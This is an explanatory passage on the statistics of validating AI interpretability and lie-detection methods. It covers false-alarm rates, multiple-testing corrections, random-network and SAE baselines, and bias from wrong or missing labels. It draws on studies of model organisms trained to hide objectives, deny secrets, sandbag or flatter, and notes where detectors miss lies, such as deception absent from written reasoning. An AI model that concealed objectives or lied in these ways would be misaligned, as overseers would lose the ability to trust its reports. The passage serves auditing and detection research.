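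In the invented example, the test left 19 of 20 clean controls unflagged, an observed specificity of 0.95. The exact 95 percent interval runs from about 75 to 99.9 percent, so the false-alarm rate might be as low as 0.1 percent or as high as 25 percent. At 25 percent, a flag would multiply the odds of a hidden objective by about 3.4, compared with 17 at the observed rate of 5 percent.

### Three kinds of negative

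The number of controls limits how precisely a study can estimate the false-alarm rate, and which false alarms it can find at all depends on the kind of control it uses.

Clean controls are working models, so they can reveal false alarms caused by the ordinary contents of trained models. For example, a test for deception might flag a model that is writing fiction or discussing fraud. A developer would meet these false alarms in practice, although some may be real problems that nobody planted.

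A null model is a network known to lack the mechanism, usually because its weights are random or shuffled. It has learned nothing, so any structure the test finds must come from the input data, the network's architecture or the analysis. A null model can't reveal false alarms caused by harmless things a model has learned, so a test could flag no random networks and still flag every trained one, whether or not it has a hidden objective.

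A matched model gets the same training as a planted model, but on harmless data. If researchers planted an objective with 40,000 synthetic documents and then trained the model not to confess, the matched model would get 40,000 documents about something innocuous and the same training against confession. Matched models can show whether a test reacts to fine-tuning in general. If all 20 planted models in the invented example were fine-tuned and the 20 controls were not, a test that detected only fine-tuning could score perfectly.

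*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of how well the activations of small language models predict human brain responses, uses two of these kinds. It uses random-weight models to test whether training improves predictions beyond what the architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the fitted predictor achieve without it. It mainly compares models trained on simple stories with models trained on code, because both went through the same training procedure and evaluation.

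### Testing many things at once

The best-known false alarm of this sort comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up the image. Sixteen voxels passed a threshold that a voxel with no response passes one time in 1,000, and several of them were clustered in the brain cavity.

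About eight of 8,064 voxels should pass such a threshold by chance, and neighbouring voxels tend to pass together because their signals are correlated. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed. Many researchers skipped this familiar precaution. In a journal article of the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that about a quarter of 260 brain-imaging studies from one journal in 2008 had reported results without a correction.

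The arithmetic is the same for a neural network. If a researcher runs $m$ independent tests on a model that contains nothing to find, and each has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m.$$

If 100 independent tests each have a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4 percent. With ten independent guesses that each have a 5 percent chance of matching something by luck, the chance of at least one lucky match is 40 percent. Testing a probe on each of 32 layers at the same 5 percent rate gives an 81 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the layers are independent. Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5 percent.

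Choosing the layer with the best score also inflates that score. A probe that guesses at random on 100 balanced test examples will be right about 50 times, but the best of 32 such probes will be right about 60 times. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, describe the same bias in methods that select the inputs with the largest apparent effect on a prediction, and call it the winner's curse. Researchers can avoid it by fixing the layer in advance, or by choosing it on one set of known cases and measuring the error rates on another. None of the primary results in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* depends on a layer chosen after seeing the scores.

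Two corrections are common when all the tests are of interest. Both start from p-values, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is nothing to find. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of tests, so with 100 tests and an allowed error of 5 percent, a result counts only if its p-value is below $0.05/100 = 0.0005$. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm, at or below 5 percent. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, but it misses many real effects.

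The Benjamini-Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. Researchers sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and report the $k$ findings with the smallest p-values. Suppose that the five smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.0080. The limits for the first five ranks are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025. If no later p-value falls below its limit either, this method reports four findings, whereas Bonferroni reports two. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively correlated ones.

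The choice between the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate depends on how the features will be used. If a single suspicious feature is enough to call a model deceptive, one false feature makes the verdict false, so the family-wise rate matters. If someone will check the features by hand, a list in which one in twenty is false may be acceptable.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies false-discovery control to SAE latents. It uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that keep their correlations but carry no extra information about the label, and selects latents that clearly outperform their copies. This limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, but the share in any one list can be higher. The paper's claim that researchers can then report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives" is therefore slightly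 too strong.

### Random networks as a null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) repeats the salmon demonstration on BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Without a correction, many of these correlations were significant at the 5 percent level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, although the network was untrained.

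A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to attribute to chance. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that some words are more common in hostile reviews. It then predicts sentiment using information from the input rather than anything the network has computed.

*The Dead Salmons* separates four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail:

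- Estimation error: the result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or nobody has corrected for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a probe shows that a concept can be read from the activations, and researchers report that the network computes it.

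Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and null models can handle much of the mismatch, but neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems. In the paper's smallest example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher disables one component, the other still reproduces the behaviour. Both circuits therefore pass the test, and this experiment can't decide between them. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 helps, because the output changes to 1, which an explanation based on B alone doesn't predict.

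The proposed remedy for false findings of the salmon kind is a test against a set of null models. Researchers first choose a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the real network. They then build $B$ null models, put each through the same analysis and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $T_b$ is the score for null model $b$ and $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the real network. Adding one to both parts keeps the false-alarm rate at its stated level for any $B$. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 null models are just enough for a single test at 5 percent.

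Running many tests requires more null models. A Bonferroni correction for 100 tests at the 0.05 level requires p-values of 0.0005 or less, which takes at least 1,999 null models. When the question is whether any layer contains the structure, a single test with $T$ defined as the best accuracy over all layers needs fewer null models. Each null model then has the same number of layers as the real network in which to score high by chance.

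Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions of the model. BERT's advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers, so this result doesn't show that BERT computes nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

A third experiment tested a small model, Pythia-160m, on the latitude and longitude of places. A probe on the initial word embeddings explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. Adding random layers on top of those embeddings reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers slightly improved it. By the final layers the trained model was clearly better than its null, so the claim holds here, but the effect is much smaller than it would appear in a comparison with chance.

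SAEs produce similar false alarms. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes, with both trained and random weights. In many settings, latents from the random models received interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

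Random weights and random directions can also be too weak as controls. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether an internal direction associated with a cue is necessary for an effect in Llama-3.2-3B. The effect was substantial and larger than with random directions matched to the geometry of the activations. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced most of it. This control is stricter because it uses the same fitting procedure and changes the activations by a similar amount.

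### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead randomised parts of the SAE to test whether the SAE's own training matters.

For their synthetic data, they drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active in each sample, and trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8). When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance in the data, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

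When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them, but the BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of 3,200, with an explained variance of about 67 percent. This is a failure of sensitivity, and it also implies many false alarms, because nearly all of the BatchTopK SAE's 3,200 latents must have matched no real feature, unless they were copies of the same three.

The true features in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. In one, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move only slightly from their random starting points. In the third, the encoder weights were random and fixed, so training could not change which patterns each latent responded to.

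| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Best random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To measure interpretability, one language model describes each latent and another uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best separates examples of a concept from other texts, then measures how well it classifies new ones. Among 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by luck. Picking the best layer raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Causal editing checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

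These results undermine the usual scores as proof that an SAE has found a model's real features, but they don't show that training is worthless. The underlying language model was fully trained, so even a random direction can pick up meaningful patterns in its activations. The last column also takes the best baseline separately for each measure. The baseline that scored 0.69 on probing scored only 0.55 on editing, and the one that scored 0.73 on editing scored 0.66 on probing. Across three model layers and two SAE types, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

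A small gap between trained and random SAEs can also mean that the measure is poor. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested this on SAEBench, the standard collection of such measures. When the same SAE was rerun with different random seeds, its single-latent probing score varied so much that scores from two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging over three seeds, but their gap of 0.03 is still close to the noise level. A newer version of the probing benchmark uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect differences of 0.004, so it would be better for repeating the comparison.

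Chanin also tested the benchmarks on cases with known answers. He trained 35 SAEs, each with room for only 4,096 features, on synthetic data that he and Garriga-Alonso had designed with 16,384 true features. He added a perfect oracle, built directly from the 4,096 most common features, and three degraded SAEs with random or shuffled weights. The features that the SAEs had no room for served as negative controls, since an SAE's score should not increase because of them under a good measure.

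Two of the measures did badly. Spurious correlation removal, which measures how well an SAE can remove a deliberate bias from a probe, ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether switching off latents damages one probe without damaging related ones, had almost no correlation with true quality on features that the SAEs could learn ($-0.03$), but a correlation of 0.42 on control features that they had no room for. At some settings, both scores also fell as SAEs trained for longer on a real model. Sparse probing did much better, tracking quality on learnable features and showing little or negative correlation on the controls. Anyone who reports that an SAE beats a random baseline should therefore first check that the measure gives a perfect SAE a higher score than imperfect ones.

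### When reasonable choices give different answers

The corrections above assume that researchers know how many tests they ran. Choices about method are harder to count. For example, an analyst might try one way of disabling components, dislike the result, then try another and report only the second.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for circuit discovery. It used GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a standard task where the model has to work out who receives something. For example, it should continue "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". Before running the main analysis, Mahale registered a plan with seven kinds of choice, including the discovery method, how to disable components, how to score the result and how large a circuit to accept. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned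 each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as that the behaviour depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41 percent) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28 percent) placed it in the late layers. If exactly one statement were true, at least 59 percent of the combinations that produced a statement would have produced a false one.

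Standardising the choices only partly removes the disagreement. Using a single scoring metric, the most influential choice, lowered the disagreement rate to 59.4 percent. Removing circuit size from the statement and comparing only circuits of the same size lowered it to about 27 percent of pairs, which still disagreed about which part of the network was responsible.

Mahale's comparison with random circuits also shows how a null can mislead. Among circuits of the same size, the discovered ones disagreed 27.5 percent of the time and the random ones 42.3 percent, so the discovered circuits do contain information, although not enough to settle the question. Overall, however, random circuits of matching sizes disagreed less often (67.7 percent) than the discovered ones, which makes circuit discovery look worse than chance. This happens because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches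 every component, so it always produces the same statement.

The exact figures may not carry over to other cases, because Mahale studied one small model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit. One scoring metric lost almost none of its combinations this way and another lost 78 percent, so a single metric accounts for about half of the statements. Still, it is fairly clear that researchers reporting an interpretability test should fix the analysis in advance, or say how many reasonable versions they tried and how many agreed.

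### How many controls a study needs

The one-sided limit for sensitivity has a counterpart for false alarms. If a test flags none of $n$ independent controls, the 95 percent upper limit on its false-alarm rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is close to $3/n$ for large $n$. For 20 controls the limit is 13.9 percent. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, report exactly this result for a fault detector that raised no false alarms on 20 components of a simulated system. They had decided beforehand to accept any limit below 20 percent, and they point out that passing does not mean the detector has no false positives.

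| Controls, none flagged | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

To support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 1 percent, you therefore need 299 controls with no alarms, or 473 if the plan allows one. Allowing one is often sensible here too, because a test with a true rate of 0.5 percent will produce no alarms on 299 controls only about 22 percent of the time.

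Few teams can assemble 299 clean language models, and fine-tuning one base model 299 times would reintroduce the clustering problem. Random networks are much easier to make in bulk, but testing 299 of them bounds only the false alarm rate on random networks. A sensible study might use many null models to check the analysis, and as many matched models and clean controls as the team can obtain, with a separate count for each kind.

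Pooling counts from different controls can produce a false-alarm rate that describes none of them. Zhu and Chang ran a second detector, designed to detect changes in conditions, on fault-free data from three levels of demand. It raised 15 alarms out of 15 at the first level, none out of 15 at the second and 14 out of 15 at the third. The pooled rate is 64 percent, but the detector's reference data came from the second level, so its alarms at the other two were correct detections of a change. A probe fitted to one family of models could show the same pattern on controls from three families, and only separate counts would reveal it.

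## When the reference labels are wrong or missing

Every error rate so far assumes that the labels are correct. In the invented example, the test missed 3 of the 20 planted models. If those three never acquired a hidden objective and only learned to give certain answers to certain questions, the test was right about them and its sensitivity was 17 out of 17. If the one flagged control had an objective that nobody planted, that flag wasn't a false alarm either.

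### Whether planted models believe what they hide

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement by a model that believes the opposite. Training a model to deny something doesn't guarantee that its denial is a lie in this sense. The model could come to believe the denial, or it could learn the denial as a reflex, with no internal sign that it is asserting something false. A lie detector that doesn't flag the denial would then be correct, but researchers who had labeled the denial a lie would count it as a miss.

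Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of downloadable model organisms used in research on lie detection and auditing, and judged that none came with enough evidence to support confident claims about the models' beliefs. For three families, including AuditBench, the developers had checked only the models' behaviour. Taylor and colleagues, who made another of the three, wrote that their sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." The developers of three more families had kept the secret or the test triggers out of the training data, but a model could still have learned to map inputs to outputs without representing the secret.

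The remaining family, Gender Secret, had the strongest evidence. Its developers trained some models to treat the user as a woman and others to treat the user as a man, and trained all of them to deny knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues tested such models on new tasks where gender matters but nobody asks about it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. One of the original models, trained to assume a female user, assumed a man 23 percent of the time. A later model, trained to assume a male user, assumed a man 49 percent of the time. Cooney and colleagues then trained their own versions, which assumed the intended gender 60 percent of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78 percent when built on Qwen 3.6 27B.

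These figures are only roughly comparable. The 23 percent is a rate of wrong assumptions, while the others are rates of intended ones. The two newest models also reason in writing before they answer, and their figures include assumptions that appear only in that reasoning. We shouldn't expect any model to reach 100 percent, because the tasks make gender relevant without requiring the model to use it. Even so, if a model assumes the user is a man in nearly a quarter of cases, "believes the user is a woman" is a doubtful label for it.

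To check beliefs in their own model organisms, Cooney and colleagues kept only the answers whose chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) clearly showed the hidden belief. They needed the new tasks because they had trained the models on examples of such reasoning, and the models might have been imitating it.

They also point out a circularity that better training can't remove. Showing that a model believes something it denies is itself a form of lie detection, so a collection of verified lies contains only lies that some method can already detect. The lies that worry developers most may be the ones that no current method detects. The problem is worst when researchers verify a belief from a model's activations, for example with an SAE feature, and then use that case to validate another test that reads the same activations.

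Asking the model directly doesn't solve the problem, because Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for AuditBench and several other families, sometimes confesses to things nobody trained into it. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 yes/no questions about its goals and training, it gave four false confessions, including one that it had a hidden objective. It also falsely confessed to four of the AuditBench behaviours in response to 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions about them, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent for two newer Qwen models. A confession from a Llama organism is therefore weak evidence that the organism knows about its own behaviour.

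Prompted lies have similar problems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a benchmark prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but also wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. The benchmark would label this answer dishonest, although it looks more like fiction than an attempt to deceive.

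A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they doubt that Gemini was just following instructions. If Gemini believed the prompt, it was not lying when it said "I am Qwen", even though the statement was false.

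Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation and watching whether the behaviour changes too. For example, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. If the model still answers wrongly after Alice explains that she knows the right answer and is only checking, it is probably responding to the name rather than trying to mislead her. Every case takes work to check, which is one reason large sets of well-labelled lies are scarce.

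### Keeping only the clear cases

Researchers can also check their planted models and discard the doubtful ones. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* before testing a new auditing method, which trains a small, random share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it openly with less training than a model that doesn't.

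One study began with 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B and registered two criteria in advance. A model had to show its trained behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show that behaviour more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. The six that failed included the ones trained to flatter users, to defer to them and to favour Russia's interests. The study's method then distinguished all seven remaining models from ordinary Qwen3-14B.

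This shows that the same kind of model can count as containing the planted behaviour or not, depending on the threshold researchers choose. It is consistent with the finding of Sheshadri and colleagues that every planted model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original, because their criterion was easier to meet and their main results are for versions based on Llama.

Screening was sensible, because a miss on a model that lacks the behaviour would not count against the method. But it limits the result to behaviours strong enough to pass the screen. For those behaviours, seven detections out of seven give an exact lower limit of 59 percent for sensitivity. A model that shows its behaviour on 40 percent of trigger prompts fails the screen, even though it has the behaviour and an auditor would want to find it.

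The detection curve in the invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of the planted models have objectives at the strength where the test detects 90 percent of them, and half at the strength where it detects 50 percent. The sensitivity for the whole set is 70 percent. If a screen removes the weaker half, the measured sensitivity rises to 90 percent, although the test hasn't changed.

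For the 13 models that Kane and colleagues started with, the detection rate could be anywhere from 7/13 to 13/13, or 54 to 100 percent, even before allowing for chance. They say they have not established the method's false-negative or false-positive rates. Running the method on the six excluded models and reporting those results separately would have narrowed the range with little extra work.

### Findings that nobody planted

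Training can also add things that researchers didn't intend. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, examined side effects in several sets of model organisms. The AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents had learned about PRISM-4, a fictional AI made by a fictional company called Nexus. When Arcadia Alignment ran the Qwen versions without the system prompt that mentions these names, the names still appeared in 15.2 percent of 18,584 completions. Among 300 of these leaks, 41 percent had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact.

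In a comment on the note, one of AuditBench's creators attributed another reported fault, broken reasoning, to the team's use of a chat format without reasoning for the Qwen models, and added that AuditBench's core results came from the Llama versions. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of general damage was weak, but agreed that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a stress test for auditing.

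These leaks can distort a validation study in both directions. An investigator gets no credit for reporting them, as with other unplanted quirks. But an investigator who reads the planted behaviour in leaked training text gets full credit, even though a model that developed the behaviour naturally would have no such text to leak. A third comment, from an independent team, described a tool that ranks completions by how much more likely they are under the organism than under a trusted reference model. The team said that an auditor with this tool averaged a detection rate of 0.73 on AuditBench, higher than with any other tool evaluated there so far.

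Researchers who suspect that a false alarm is a real finding should investigate it, but they should examine some of the unflagged controls equally closely. If they re-examine only the flagged controls, the test's scores can improve but can't get worse. Suppose that in the invented example, they find a hidden objective in the flagged control. Relabeling it as a positive raises sensitivity from 17/20 to 18/21 and specificity from 19/20 to 19/19. The other 19 controls might also contain hidden objectives, and each control that does would be a miss.

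### What wrong labels do to measured accuracy

Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, distinguishes a test's true sensitivity and specificity from its *apparent* ones, which measure agreement with the reference labels. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that have the target condition, and let $Se$ and $Sp$ be the test's true sensitivity and specificity. The labels have a sensitivity $s_1$ and a specificity $s_0$ of their own. If the test and the labels make their errors independently, then

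$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{\pi\, Se\, s_1 + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)(1-s_0)}{\pi\, s_1 + (1-\pi)(1-s_0)},$$

$$\text{apparent specificity} = \frac{(1-\pi)\, Sp\, s_0 + \pi\,(1-Se)(1-s_1)}{(1-\pi)\, s_0 + \pi\,(1-s_1)}.$$

"Independently" here means that, among cases with the same true status, the test is no more likely to be wrong when the label is wrong.

Suppose that half of 1,000 transcripts contain a lie, the labels have a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, and the test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent. The expected counts are:

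| | Labelled a lie | Labelled honest |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags it | 365 | 135 |
| Test does not flag it | 85 | 415 |

The apparent sensitivity is 365/450, or 81 percent, and the apparent specificity is 415/550, or 75 percent. The test seems to raise a false alarm on a quarter of honest transcripts, but two thirds of those 135 alarms are for lies mislabeled as honest. Against the same labels, even a perfect test would have an apparent sensitivity of only 89 percent and an apparent specificity of only 82 percent.

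Label errors this large are plausible. Cooney and colleagues examined a published dataset in which a model answers multiple-choice questions on dangerous topics. If the model answers correctly in neutral contexts but wrongly when told the answer would help someone cause harm, the dataset labels the wrong answer a lie. They had another language model check the answer key, and it disputed 13 percent of the labels on honest samples and 34 percent of those on lies. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 66 percent and a specificity of 87 percent. The actual effect may be smaller, because the checking model can make mistakes, and a model that believes the key's wrong answer but gives a different one is still lying.

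Automatic labels can also be wrong because the labeling procedure looks for only one sign of the condition. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined labels for whether an AI agent had checked a tool's output. Agents often corrected a wrong output silently, and a detector that looks only for a second run of the tool will miss those corrections. The paper recommends keeping the original output, the value the agent used and the detector's label together, so that readers can see what the label was based on.

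### When the test and the labels share their errors

Label errors that are independent of the test's errors usually make a good test look worse, but errors that the two share can make it look better. Suppose that, in the same 1,000 transcripts, the test's 50 misses are all lies that the labels also missed, and its 50 false alarms are all honest transcripts that the labels wrongly call lies. The test is still wrong on 100 transcripts, but it agrees with every "lie" label, so its apparent sensitivity is 100 percent and its apparent specificity is 500/550, or 91 percent.

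Labels based on the chain of thought carry this risk. Smith and colleagues note that such labels count any deception that a model doesn't put into words as benign. Cooney and colleagues instead dropped answers whose reasoning didn't show the hidden belief, which also favours a judge that reads the reasoning. They acknowledge that this partly explains why their chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained organisms, while their other detectors reached only 0.50 to 0.65.

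A hypothetical set of 100 lies and 100 honest transcripts shows how strong the effect could be. The written reasoning reveals 70 of the lies. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 65 of those 70 and none of the other 30. A probe catches 70 percent of each group, or 49 of the 70 and 21 of the 30. The judge and the probe each also flag 5 honest transcripts.

| | Judge: sensitivity, specificity | Probe: sensitivity, specificity |
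|---|---|---|
| True values | 65%, 95% | 70%, 95% |
| 30 silent lies labelled honest | 93%, 96% | 70%, 80% |
| 30 silent lies removed | 93%, 95% | 70%, 95% |

The probe is actually slightly better, but it looks much worse in both versions of the study. When the silent lies are labeled honest, its 21 most valuable detections count as false alarms.

Medical tests have the same difficulty when a test and its reference use the same sample. Obradović re-examined a rapid COVID-19 test that researchers had compared with a laboratory PCR test. If a swab picks up no virus from an infected person, both tests are likely to miss the infection. The rapid test's apparent false-negative rate was 15.4 percent, but if the PCR test finds 90 percent of infections and never gives a false positive, the estimated true rate is between 20 and 23.9 percent.

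### Correcting for imperfect labels

If researchers know the labels' sensitivity and specificity, they can run the formulas for apparent accuracy backwards. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared methods for doing this. The best, due to Staquet and colleagues, uses the total number of cases $N$, the number $g$ that the test flags, the number $e$ labelled positive, and the number $b$ that the test flags but the labels call negative:

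$$Se = \frac{g\, s_0 - b}{e - N(1-s_0)}.$$

The denominator is the number of positive labels minus a correction for false ones. For the 1,000 transcripts with independent errors, the formula gives $(500 \times 0.9 - 135)/(450 - 100) = 315/350$, or 90 percent, which is the true sensitivity. A similar formula recovers the specificity.

Correcting for errors in the reference can shift a test's estimated sensitivity enough to change a decision. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed a study of a cell test for precancerous changes, which had used biopsies as the reference. The test's apparent sensitivity was 65 percent. Earlier work had estimated the biopsies' sensitivity at 74 percent and specificity at 91 percent. With these values, the Staquet method gave a corrected sensitivity of 89 percent for the cell test, while Brenner's method gave 50 percent. In simulations where the test's errors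 were independent of the reference's, the Staquet method came close to the true values and Brenner's estimates were usually too low.

Even the better method becomes unstable when the condition is very rare or very common. When there are few true cases, most positive labels may be mistakes. The denominator of the formula is then close to zero, so small chance variations change the result enormously. At a base rate of 1 percent, the simulated estimates of sensitivity averaged in the trillions. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn that the method can fail this way when the base rate is below 10 percent or above 90 percent. It is therefore unsuitable for a natural set of transcripts in which one in a thousand contains a lie.

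The correction also fails when errors are correlated. For the transcripts with fully shared errors, it gives a sensitivity of 114 percent, which is clearly impossible. Milder overlap is harder to notice. By chance alone, the test and the labels would both miss 10 of the same lies. If they both missed 25, with their errors on honest transcripts still independent, the corrected sensitivity and specificity would both be 94 percent, which is plausible but too high.

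Obradović drops the assumption of independence and calculates every pair of true sensitivity and specificity that the counts allow. For the table with 365, 135, 85 and 415 transcripts, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 63 to 93 percent, and the specificity must equal it. If the test has at least a 50 percent chance of repeating each error in the labels, the upper limit falls to 78 percent. The apparent sensitivity of 81 percent would then be too high, although it was too low under independence. These ranges don't include sampling error, which would widen them.

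Discrepancy analysis re-checks only the cases where the test and the labels disagree. This may take less work, but experts generally advise against it because it produces biased estimates, according to the earlier review of methods by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues. In the shared-error example, the test and the labels disagree on only 50 transcripts, all of them lies that the test caught. After a perfect re-check of those 50, the test would have a measured sensitivity and specificity of 100 percent, even though the test and the labels were both wrong on another 100 transcripts that nobody re-checked.

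### Estimating accuracy without a trusted reference

Sometimes nobody knows how accurate the labels are. Latent class models treat each case's true status as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of agreement among several tests. Hui and Walter's well-known 1980 version uses two tests in two populations with different base rates.

For interpretability, the two populations might be transcripts from conversations where a model has a reason to lie and transcripts from ordinary ones. The two tests might be a probe and a human reviewer. If the base rate in population $k$ is $\pi_k$, the share of transcripts that both tests flag is

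$$P_k(+,+) = \pi_k\, Se_1\, Se_2 + (1-\pi_k)(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2).$$

The two tests can give four combinations of results in each population. The shares of these combinations add up to one, so each population supplies three independent numbers, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates. The equations have two solutions, which differ only in which label is "lie" and which is "honest", and researchers choose the one in which the tests do better than chance.

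This method works without any known cases, but it needs strong assumptions. The base rates must differ between the two populations. Each test must have the same accuracy in both, which would be false if lies told under pressure were easier to detect than casual ones. The two tests' errors must also be independent among cases with the same true status in each population.

Two probes trained on the same activations almost certainly violate the last assumption, that their errors are independent. If the model doesn't represent a lie at the layer they read, both will miss it. If fiction produces activations similar to those for lying, both may flag it. Probes trained on the same examples will also learn the same mistakes from wrong labels. In the extreme case, two identical probes with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent agree on every transcript. The equations then give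 both probes a sensitivity and specificity of 100 percent, because probes that made independent errors would sometimes disagree.

The condition that both tests detect may not be lying. If two probes both respond to fiction, they would get excellent scores for detecting fiction, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. A second test is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as a log of the model's actions, although some cases may still be difficult for both tests.

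With two tests and two populations, estimating the six unknowns takes all six numbers, leaving none to check the assumptions. A third population would add three numbers and only one unknown. More complex models can allow for some dependence between tests. However, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models that assumed different kinds of dependence fitted the same data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. A good fit therefore can't establish which estimate is right.

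### When most cases have no label

Labels can also be missing because people check mainly what the test has flagged, which causes verification bias. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, gives the example of mammography, where patients with a negative mammogram usually don't get the pathology test that could reveal a missed cancer.

Suppose a probe flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm that 40 of the 50 contain a lie. This shows that 80 percent of the flags were correct, but it gives almost no information about sensitivity, which is 100 percent if the other 950 transcripts are all honest and 4 percent (40/990) if they all contain lies. Specificity could be anywhere from 0 to 99 percent.

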